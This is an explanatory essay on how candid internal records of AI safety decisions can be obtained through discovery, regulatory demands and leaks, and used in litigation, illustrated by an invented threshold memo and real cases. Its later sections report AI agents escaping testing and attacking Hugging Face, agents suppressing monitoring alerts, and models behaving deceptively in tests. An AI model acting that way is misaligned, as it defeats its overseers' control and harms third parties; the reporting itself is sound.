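# Candor and legal exposure in written reasons for AI safety decisions

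## What records show why a safety decision was made, and who can obtain them?

Several times a year, AI developers decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. They also occasionally change the rules they use to decide. Most of these decisions leave something in writing, such as a memo, a line in the minutes or an argument in a chat channel. A decision record is a document that states what the company decided, who decided it, on what evidence and for what reasons. Colleagues, auditors and regulators use decision records to check earlier judgments or build on them. Opposing lawyers, investigators and journalists can use the same documents for their own purposes, and the people who write them usually know this.

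Many of the rules are in safety frameworks, policies in which developers define which AI capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an early one in 2023 called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Under a framework, a developer might commit to testing each new model's ability to break into computer networks, and to holding back any model that scores too high until stronger protections are ready. The developer writes the framework, applies it and can amend it, so outsiders who notice a rule change often cannot tell why the company made it.

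### An invented example

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that solves 20% or more of a set of 50 hacking tasks unless extra safeguards are in place. Two weeks before a planned release, the new model solves 12 of the 50 tasks (24%) on one run and 9 (18%) on a second. If the tasks are independent and the model's true success rate is exactly 20%, the standard error of the score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so chance alone could produce either result. The test therefore cannot show whether the model's true success rate is above or below the threshold. Management drops the fixed threshold and asks a panel of senior experts to judge the model on all the evidence, and the panel clears it for release.

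A manager writes a memo giving two reasons for the change. The first is that the test is too noisy to support a yes-or-no rule. The second is that a rival is about to release a comparable model, and the company would miss its launch if it spent two months building a better test. One evaluator on the team that ran the test objects in writing that the company is changing the rule after seeing a score that broke it, and that it should reduce the noise by adding more tasks to the test.

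The noise, the rival and the awkward timing are all real, and a fair-minded reader could think the change right or wrong. Because the memo includes the commercial motive and the dissent, it is a candid rationale, meaning a written account of the real motives and doubts behind a decision, including unflattering ones. It is also a contemporaneous record because the manager wrote it when the company made the decision, before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

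### Where the reasons end up

The decision would leave records besides the memo. The board's minutes might record in one sentence that the directors discussed and approved an amendment to the framework. The evaluation report would explain the noise in the results by giving the scores, the number of runs and the caveats, but it would leave out the rival. Comments on drafts and version history can reveal more than the final text. They may show, for example, that someone named the rival in Monday's draft and deleted the name on Tuesday.

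People write chat messages more quickly and less carefully than memos. An engineer who types "we can't lose to them again" may be stating the company's motive or just grumbling, and an outsider will have trouble telling which. Executives also keep private notes. If a manager asked an AI assistant to draft a memo, or to make the case for a safety change sound stronger, a log may preserve the prompts and discarded drafts.

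A US court would make almost no distinction among these records. Federal Rule 34, reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), covers documents and electronic information "stored in any medium" if the company has them in its possession, custody or control. That wording covers a log of a manager's conversation with a chatbot as readily as a signed memo.

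### Civil discovery

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and give testimony. Only a party to the suit can use it, so anyone seeking records this way first needs a legal claim. In the example, the claimant could be a hospital whose network an attacker shut down with the model's help, or an investor who believes the company misdescribed its safeguards.

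The company would not have to hand over the memo unless the hospital's lawyers asked for it. At the start of a case, each side discloses the documents it may use to support its own position, which probably won't include the evaluator's objection. The lawyers would have to describe what they want with "reasonable particularity", and a request for all documents about changes to release thresholds would probably be specific enough. The company then has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must give its grounds and state whether it is withholding any documents. The lawyers can also question the evaluator under oath and seek copies from people outside the lawsuit, such as an independent testing firm. If the company defies a court order to produce the memo, it risks being held in contempt or having the court treat the disputed facts as settled against it.

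Allman (2016), in *Proportionality Today*, explains that since an amendment to Rule 26 a party can obtain information only if it is both relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance depends on what the suit is about, so the memo would be highly relevant to the hospital's negligence claim but irrelevant to a caterer's claim over an unpaid bill. Information that meets both tests need not be admissible at trial, so the company cannot withhold the memo merely because a judge might keep it from the jury.

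Judges decide whether a search is proportionate by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. These factors give the threshold memo little protection, because it is short, it costs almost nothing to produce, and the hospital has no other way to learn what it contains. They might well protect the company from having to search a year of AI assistant logs for every employee.

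A judge may grant only part of a request for records. In its trade secret suit against OpenAI, Apple accuses the company of using former Apple employees to get secret information. In October 2026 the judge allowed Apple to obtain testimony from OpenAI employees and some related documents, but not everything it had asked for, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026).

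A company can withhold documents from discovery if they are covered by legal privilege, which mainly protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. It must state that it is claiming privilege and describe what it is withholding, so the other side learns that the documents exist.

### Protective orders and sealing

A document handed to an opponent in discovery can still be kept from the public. Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can issue a protective order restricting who may see discovery material or how they may use it. The grounds include embarrassment and undue burden, and the rule specifically covers trade secrets and other confidential research. The developer would almost certainly ask for such an order, and the memo might then go only to the hospital's lawyers.

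When a lawyer attaches the memo to a motion, it becomes part of the court's file, and the public can generally read it unless a judge seals it. US courts presume public access, so the company would need to justify secrecy again, this time for a document that the judge may have relied on in ruling.

Private notes by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued OpenAI for fraud and breach of charitable trust over its change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. Brockman's notes, which Musk calls a diary, were under seal, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of them in her public order refusing to end the case before trial, as the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. At about the same time, in January 2026, Swift's *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against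 Musk* reported on diary passages and Brockman's sworn testimony about them in newly unsealed filings. OpenAI's rebuttal, *The truth Elon left out*, reproduces a passage of Musk's filing that quotes the diary. Fortune (2026) printed text messages between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from pretrial documents.

OpenAI won in May 2026, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not reach the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). By then the notes had been public for four months. Even a developer that expects to win any lawsuit over its threshold memo therefore has reason to worry that the memo could become public.

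### Litigation holds

A company may delete old files on a routine schedule, but once it is in a lawsuit or anticipates one, it must take reasonable steps to keep electronic material that may be relevant. Its lawyers normally send staff a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting such material. The duty can begin well before anyone files a complaint. In the example, news that an attacker had used the model against a hospital would probably trigger it.

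Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records that the company should have kept and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm. If there is a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge may presume that the lost material was unfavorable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against the company. Judges can also act before any records are lost. In Apple's suit, the judge put OpenAI on a faster timetable for producing some documents and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

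The rule applies to records that existed and disappeared. If the manager had explained the decision aloud instead of writing the memo, a hold would have nothing to preserve.

### Regulators' demands

A regulator can ask for the memo without suing anybody. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it can send as the first step of an investigation. The FTC (2025) notes in an overview of its powers that such a demand can require existing documents, oral testimony, and written reports or answers to questions. The power to require written answers matters for companies that keep few records. If no memo existed, the agency could order the developer to explain in writing why it dropped the threshold, and then question the people involved.

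The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers shows how widely regulators can seek such records. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed the inquiry. METR evaluates AI models from outside the companies that build them, so the agency may be interested in an evaluator's files as well as the developer's. On October 14 the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, after incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI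 promised to "engage constructively". On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

A demand like these would probably reach the threshold memo. The public knows of the demands only through press accounts of their general categories, but a memo on when to release a model without extra protections is hard to exclude from "safeguarding practices". The request for marketing material fits the law the agency enforces, under which a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Investigators can compare what a company told its customers with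 what its staff told one another.

The company can contest the demand. According to the FTC's guidance for recipients, it can negotiate the scope and raise claims of privilege at a meeting with agency staff within 14 days. Within 20 days of receiving the demand, it can also petition to have it narrowed or withdrawn, and the full Commission rules on the petition. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys the court. However, the FTC publishes petitions and its decisions on them, so a company that petitions to keep a document private also makes public that the agency wants it.

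The FTC normally keeps what a company hands over confidential. It does not release the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records, or pass them to the press, competitors or private lawyers. It may give them to Congress or other law enforcement agencies on request, and it can use them in its own case after warning the company, so that the company can ask a court for protection. The FTC ordinarily keeps even the existence of an investigation confidential, but an agency spokesperson confirmed these subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. From the day a demand arrives, the recipient must suspend any routine deletion of related documents, including those it believes are privileged.

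State governments have similar powers. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its chatbot's users. Curi noted that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about their safety on the same day the FTC sent its demands. Such a suit can lead to discovery, so investigators and opposing lawyers can obtain the same document in the same year.

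### Shareholders, employees and thieves

Shareholders have narrower access. Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain corporate records, more often board minutes than chat messages. The company can usually require the shareholder to keep the records confidential, and the public learns what they contain mainly if the shareholder later sues.

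Employees don't need legal process to obtain the memo because they already have it. The evaluator who objected could take it to a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. US law prohibits retaliation for some of these disclosures, but the protection depends on the statute, what the person reports and who receives it, and it tends to be weaker for disclosures to the press. A regulator would normally keep the memo inside its investigation, while a newspaper would print the line about the rival.

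Departing staff and intruders may take files for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. The allegation concerns product plans, but safety memos often sit on the same systems. No judge reviews a theft for relevance or proportionality beforehand, as one can with a discovery request. The company can sue afterwards, but it would then have to open some of its own files to discovery.

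### Why a lawyer might advise against the memo

The memo as the manager wrote it is useful inside the company. The next model may also score near 20%, and whoever handles that release will want to know why the last group made the change, as would an auditor or a regulator. If the reason was noise, a bigger test would help. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls from about 6 points to under 2, and the company could restore the fixed threshold. A bigger test will not help much if the group was responding to the rival, because the next rival launch will put the same pressure on whatever rule is then in force. The evaluator's objection is useful too, because once it is in writing, somebody has to answer it or visibly leave it unanswered.

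A careful lawyer reading the draft would notice that the sentence about the rival does nothing to show that the model is safe and would look bad quoted alone. Nobody can predict which lawsuit or investigation will come, so nobody can know who will eventually read the memo. A judge might limit the damage with a protective order, but that decision would come years later. The lawyer's client is the company, which carries the risk of candor along with the managers named in the memo, while most of the benefits go to successors and outsiders.

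Some lawyers would still want the full account on file, because evidence of honest deliberation can help a defendant. Others would tell the manager to keep the paragraph about noise and discuss the rival only in person. The shorter memo would contain nothing false, but a successor who relied on it would spend two months building a better test and expect that to solve the problem.

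## How can a candid written reason be used against a developer?

Suppose the hospital's lawyers obtain the threshold memo as the manager first wrote it. It contains a test score above the company's own limit, a remark about a rival's launch and an evaluator's objection. The lawyers have to persuade a judge to admit the memo as evidence, then connect its sentences to the elements of a legal claim, which are the facts a claimant must prove to win.

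### Getting the memo admitted

US courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. That objection is weak when the statement is the company's own, because the company can call the author to testify. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) therefore lets a party use its opponent's statements against it. The rule includes statements employees made about matters within their job while they held it, so it covers the manager's memo and probably the engineer's chat message about not losing to the rival, even if the engineer had no authority to speak for the company.

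The company cannot use the same rule to show the jury its own favorable statements. It needs another basis for admitting them.

California's state courts, which are hearing several of the suits against OpenAI, apply a narrower version of this rule. An employee's statement counts as the company's only if the company authorized that person to speak on the subject, so statements by senior people are more likely to qualify. Lawyers there often offer a document for a purpose other than proving that its contents are true. The evaluator's objection is hearsay if the hospital uses it to prove that the test needed more tasks, but not if the hospital uses it only to prove that management had received a warning, because the warning's accuracy does not matter for that purpose.

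A federal judge can still exclude the line about the rival under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The company would surely ask for this but would probably lose, because the line helps to explain why the company dropped its threshold. It would have a better chance of excluding a tasteless joke that didn't help explain the decision.

### Foreseeability and knowledge

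The hospital's most obvious claim is negligence. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the damage. The harm must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer would have anticipated harm of this general kind. This test doesn't depend on whether this developer anticipated the harm, so a company that writes nothing down can still lose on foreseeability.

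The memo makes the hospital's case easier to prove. Managers who debated a limit on the model's hacking skills can hardly testify that nobody expected those skills to help a hacker. But the published safety framework already shows most of this, and the company cannot retract it.

Courts also have to decide how specifically a developer must have foreseen the harm. A woman suing over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a California suit, another woman alleges that the company knew her stalker, a ChatGPT user, was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A frank memo about a model's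 risks would be weak evidence that the company knew about one user, and much weaker than an alert about that user's account, which software can generate without anyone being candid.

US courts sometimes decide whether care was reasonable by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that holding the model back until safeguards were ready would have cost the developer $20 million, and that the safeguards would have prevented attacks causing $500 million in damage. If the chance of such attacks was 1%, the expected loss was $5 million and the release was reasonable. At 10%, the expected loss was $50 million and the release was negligent. The break-even point is 4%. The memo helps the hospital establish B, because the manager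 wrote in it that delay would mean missing a launch.

A developer's knowledge of a risk matters less in some product liability claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another suit over alleged harm from ChatGPT, claims negligence as well as strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. A claimant can usually prove a design defect without proving that the maker knew of it. For failure to warn, the claimant must show that the maker knew of the risk or could have known, given the science of the time.

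### Recklessness and punitive damages

Recklessness generally goes beyond carelessness and requires that the company was aware of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. A written reason is much more dangerous here because it may be the only direct evidence of what managers were thinking.

Even the respectable half of the threshold memo could be used against the company. The manager explained the noise to show that a score of 24% did not prove the model was over the limit, but the explanation also shows that management knew it might be. The two runs together produced 21 successes in 100 attempts, so on those figures alone the odds that the model was over the limit were roughly even. The hospital's lawyers would say that the company knew this and chose not to check. The company would answer that a panel of experts had examined the rest of the evidence, which might be a good answer.

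Compensatory damages reimburse the hospital's losses and do not normally rise because the defendant knew of the danger. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, depend heavily on the defendant's state of mind. In California, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a corporation, the claimant must also tie the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent, so the memo's distribution list could matter as much as its text.

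The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. If the hospital lost $10 million, a jury that found malice could in principle add nearly $100 million in punitive damages, for a total of nearly $110 million.

None of this proves causation. The attacker might have managed with another model, or the attack might have succeeded even with the missing safeguards in place. The memo, however frank, provides no evidence on either point.

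### Misleading public statements

Suppose the company announced that it had dropped the threshold because the test was too noisy. That is true, but it leaves out the rival. An investor who sued for fraud would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it, and that investors relied on it and lost money. The memo would be strong evidence of what the company knew. The two sides could still argue over whether the omission was important enough to mislead anybody.

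Consumer protection law often requires less. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant it to. The memo would then matter more to the size of the penalty, because a judge considers willfulness, among other factors, when setting it.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, and had relied on substitute tests and internal expert judgment. If the dispute reached discovery, the notes behind those judgments would be an obvious target.

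### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

Under the Hand formula, companies should compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A company that does this in writing is following the legal test, but a plaintiff can use the document in court as evidence that the company put a price on human lives.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service written accounts of cases in which a car's design defect led to fatal fires. In some versions the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and in others it had not. Participants tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had done this analysis. Placing a higher value on each life did not reduce the awards and seemed to increase them, perhaps because participants used the company's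 figure as a starting point for their own.

Viscusi's experiment is better evidence about candor than any real lawsuit, because the defect and the deaths were the same whatever the company had written. But the participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury. No defense witness explained to them why regulators use the same method as the company, and no judge could reduce the award afterwards. Viscusi also compared only companies that analyzed the risk with companies that did not. A company that analyzed the risk without writing the analysis down might fare worse than either if an employee described it under oath.

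The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. In a 1973 memo, two Ford engineers estimated that a change to reduce fuel leaks would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks. They expected it to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued these benefits at about $49.5 million, using $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle. The magazine Mother Jones made the memo famous in 1977, and many people came to believe Ford had calculated that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the car.

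Gary Schwartz, a law professor, rebutted that story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The engineers had analyzed fires after rollovers, but the Pinto lawsuits were about rear-end collisions. The engineers' figures covered a year's sales by the whole US auto industry. Ford had sent the analysis to the federal auto safety regulator to oppose a proposed rule, and the dollar value per death came from the regulator. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the civil case that made the Pinto notorious, the judge did not let the plaintiffs use the memo to support punitive damages.

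The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages anyway, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The jurors had seen Ford's crash tests, in which prototypes leaked fuel, and evidence that changes costing about $15 per car would have made the tank much safer. They had also seen an internal report estimating that Ford would save $20.9 million by delaying fuel-tank improvements. In 1981 an appeals court upheld the reduced award and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Other written comparisons of cost and safety therefore helped win the case without the famous memo.

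The publicity also affected Ford's criminal trial. Indiana prosecuted the company for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, steady hostile publicity, including claims about Ford's own tests, raised passions before the trial. Ford persuaded the court to move the case about fifty miles because it could not expect a fair hearing locally. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

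Even if a Ford lawyer had kept every dollar figure out of the files, he or she would still have had to deal with the crash tests. The developer in the invented example is in much the same position, because it can delete the sentence about the rival but cannot run a safety program without recording that the model solved 12 of 50 tasks.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. The suit includes product liability, negligence and wrongful death claims.

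Two of the allegations are about safety decisions. The first is that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressure to finish the tests in about a week. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners, though it conceded the launch had been stressful for its teams.

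The second allegation, which the family added in October 2025, is about the rules for the model's behavior. According to the amended complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before the GPT-4o launch, the company instructed the model to stay in such conversations and not change the subject or quit. In February 2025 it moved suicide from its list of prohibited topics to those requiring special care. The family claims OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. On that basis, the family now accuses the company of intentional misconduct as well as carelessness, which could allow larger punitive damages.

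OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, saying that ChatGPT had urged the boy more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. More than a year after the Raines sued, OpenAI still faced several suits over suicides, delusions and violence among ChatGPT users (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

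The Raines' case, as pleaded, depends very little on candid internal writing. OpenAI publishes its behavior rules, so anyone can compare the versions. The family had the chat logs from their son's phone. They also allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If so, those automated flags are strong evidence of what the company could have known.

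The reason for the rule change is unclear. A chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as a distressed person mentions suicide may leave that person worse off, so OpenAI could have had a good clinical reason to change the rule. It could also have been worried about losing users, as the family alleges, or had both reasons. A candid rationale from 2024 would help settle the question, and each side has grounds to fear what it might contain.

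### Musk v. OpenAI

Candid writing mattered much more in Elon Musk's suit, because Musk accused OpenAI's founders of fraud, and fraud depends on what the speaker believed at the time. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent that claim to trial in January 2026, she pointed to two records from 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In September, Shivon Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board, emailed Musk that Greg Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote privately that he could not say they were committed to it. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he added, referring to a type of for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

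The two records look bad together, but the judge decided only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk, not that anybody lied. The note can also be read innocently, as Brockman refusing to make a promise he might not keep. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and argued that the surrounding entries supported a very different account. Private notes rarely include the context a stranger would need, because the author already knows it.

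When Musk earlier asked the same judge to block OpenAI's conversion before trial, she called emails about the founders' motives "highly suggestive" but found that they were not enough on their own, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. One difference is the standard of proof. Musk had to show that he was likely to win to stop the conversion, but to reach a jury he needed only a genuine dispute over the facts, which candid notes are particularly likely to create.

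Observers disagreed about how much the documents mattered at the trial. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called Brockman's journal entry the most damaging evidence against the company. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) said no conclusive evidence had yet emerged, and quoted the judge's remark that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. The jurors did not have to settle this, because they found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that they deliberated for two hours and that the judge accepted their advisory verdict. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

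No court has found that Brockman's note proves fraud, but the note helped get Musk's fraud claim to trial. His separate claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust rested largely on the terms of his donations and would have gone to trial anyway. Outside the courtroom, texts between Sam Altman and a former OpenAI executive became memes and parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a call published by Economic Security Project, campaigners asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI over its nonprofit assets, partly because of evidence Musk had obtained for his private lawsuit.

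### California v. OpenAI

Bonta did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses nearly every legal idea described above. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and failed to follow its own policies, including, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a promise of continuous monitoring in its safety framework.

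The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims that a party has reason to believe but cannot yet prove. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case has just begun, and no court has tested the claims.

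Bonta's office had few candid internal documents when it wrote the complaint. It had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, and says it received publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state therefore based its case mostly on the attack and on what OpenAI had chosen to disclose. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state put that number in the complaint's introduction. Boone noted that Bonta also used OpenAI's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

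OpenAI's disclosures supplied much of the evidence, so it could fairly complain that the state is punishing it for openness. But silence would not have hidden the attack, because Hugging Face knew about it before OpenAI did. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. A company in this position can expect its opponent to quote its disclosures and also object to anything it withholds.

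This suit depends mainly on the conduct itself. If agents did break into other companies' systems, the state can argue public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety, without a frank memo. Internal reasons would matter more to the claims that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and misled the public about them. They could also affect the penalty. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus an injunction and the surrender of profits. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the civil penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement, or every consumer who received one, as a separate violation.

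Other states have also sued. In June, Florida accused OpenAI and Altman of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and relies on information and belief for everything else. Florida therefore still has to prove the accusation about internal warnings, and discovery is the natural way to seek evidence for it. The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 filed separately but used the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). With so many related cases, one frank memo could become an exhibit in several courts.

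### Meta's chatbot standards

A document can do a developer serious damage before anyone files a lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot responses were acceptable. It permitted chatbots to engage children in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

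Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. A day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded the drafts and the names of the people responsible. By the end of the month, 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies warning them about harm to children. Meta also announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

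The Meta document contained rules and examples for reviewers to apply, with little about why anyone had chosen them, so it was not a candid rationale. The scandal was mainly about the conduct Meta had permitted, and a company that permits such conversations deserves the bad press. The detail did make the story worse for Meta, because reporters could quote exactly what it allowed. A vaguer rulebook would have been harder to quote, but it would also have left reviewers guessing about what a chatbot could say to a child.

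## When does a written reason protect the developer?

The hospital's lawyers will tell the jury why the company dropped its threshold, whether or not the company wrote down its reasons. They will say that managers saw a score above the threshold, thought of the rival's launch and dropped the threshold. Without a memo from the time, the company has to answer with what its managers remember several years later. Jurors can dismiss those memories more easily than a memo, because they know the managers have good reason to remember the decision favorably.

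### Proving that the company took care

To use the memo in its own defense, the developer needs an exception to the hearsay rule. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) admits business records if someone with knowledge of the events made the record at about the time they happened, and if the business makes such records routinely. A developer that writes a memo for every release can probably meet this test, but one that writes a single memo after an attack probably can't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railroad use a statement its train engineer had given two days after a crossing accident, because the statement was useful mainly for litigation and had little to do with running trains.

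The memo's date also helps if the hospital's lawyers accuse the manager of inventing the noise explanation for the trial. The company can generally show that the manager gave the same explanation before there was any reason to invent it. The lawyers would reply that the manager had a reason all along, because the launch depended on that explanation.

The memo's biggest weakness as a defense is that it compares only two options, releasing the model or delaying it two months for a better test. On the earlier figures, a 10% chance of attacks makes it negligent to release the model with no extra precautions, because the expected loss of $50 million exceeds the $20 million cost of holding it back. But if the company could cut the chance of attacks to 1% by spending $3 million on software that detects hacking requests and blocks the accounts behind them, the expected loss would fall to $5 million.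 Also holding the model back would cost another $20 million and prevent at most $5 million of expected damage, so under the Hand formula the company could reasonably release the model with monitoring.

Plaintiffs in negligence cases usually point to a precaution that the defendant should have taken. A developer that considered the precaution and wrote down why a cheaper one was enough already has a response. The reasons have to be good, though, because careful notes do not make a bad decision reasonable. Comparing the precautions in dollars is also risky, since Viscusi's mock jurors tended to punish companies for doing so.

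The record may help more against punitive damages. It is hard to persuade a jury that managers consciously disregarded other people's safety if they paid for a precaution and wrote down why they thought it would work. A similar record could help a developer that relies on the good-faith exception in SB 53, California's AI safety law.

### The business judgment rule

Records have a stronger effect in company law. If a release went badly enough, the developer's shareholders might claim that its directors harmed the company by approving it. They would normally bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money recovered.

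Directors of Delaware corporations, which include Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm, can rely on the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts will not second-guess independent, disinterested directors who act in good faith and follow an appropriate decision-making process (Aronstam and Ross, 2010). A judge therefore asks how the directors reached the decision and normally does not assess whether it was wise. Most of their defense is a record of what they read, whom they questioned and which options they discussed.

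The classic case of an uninformed decision is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale in a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without any written summary of the terms. Although the price was well above the market price of the shares, the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves. By contrast, in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery let stand a decision by directors of a supermarket group to suspend and later fire its chief executive. After a trial with nearly 500 exhibits, the judge found that they had acted in good faith.

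The memo's line about the rival would also trouble a Delaware judge much less than it would a jury, because directors are supposed to care whether the company misses a launch. The line would be damaging only if the record suggested that they had considered nothing else.

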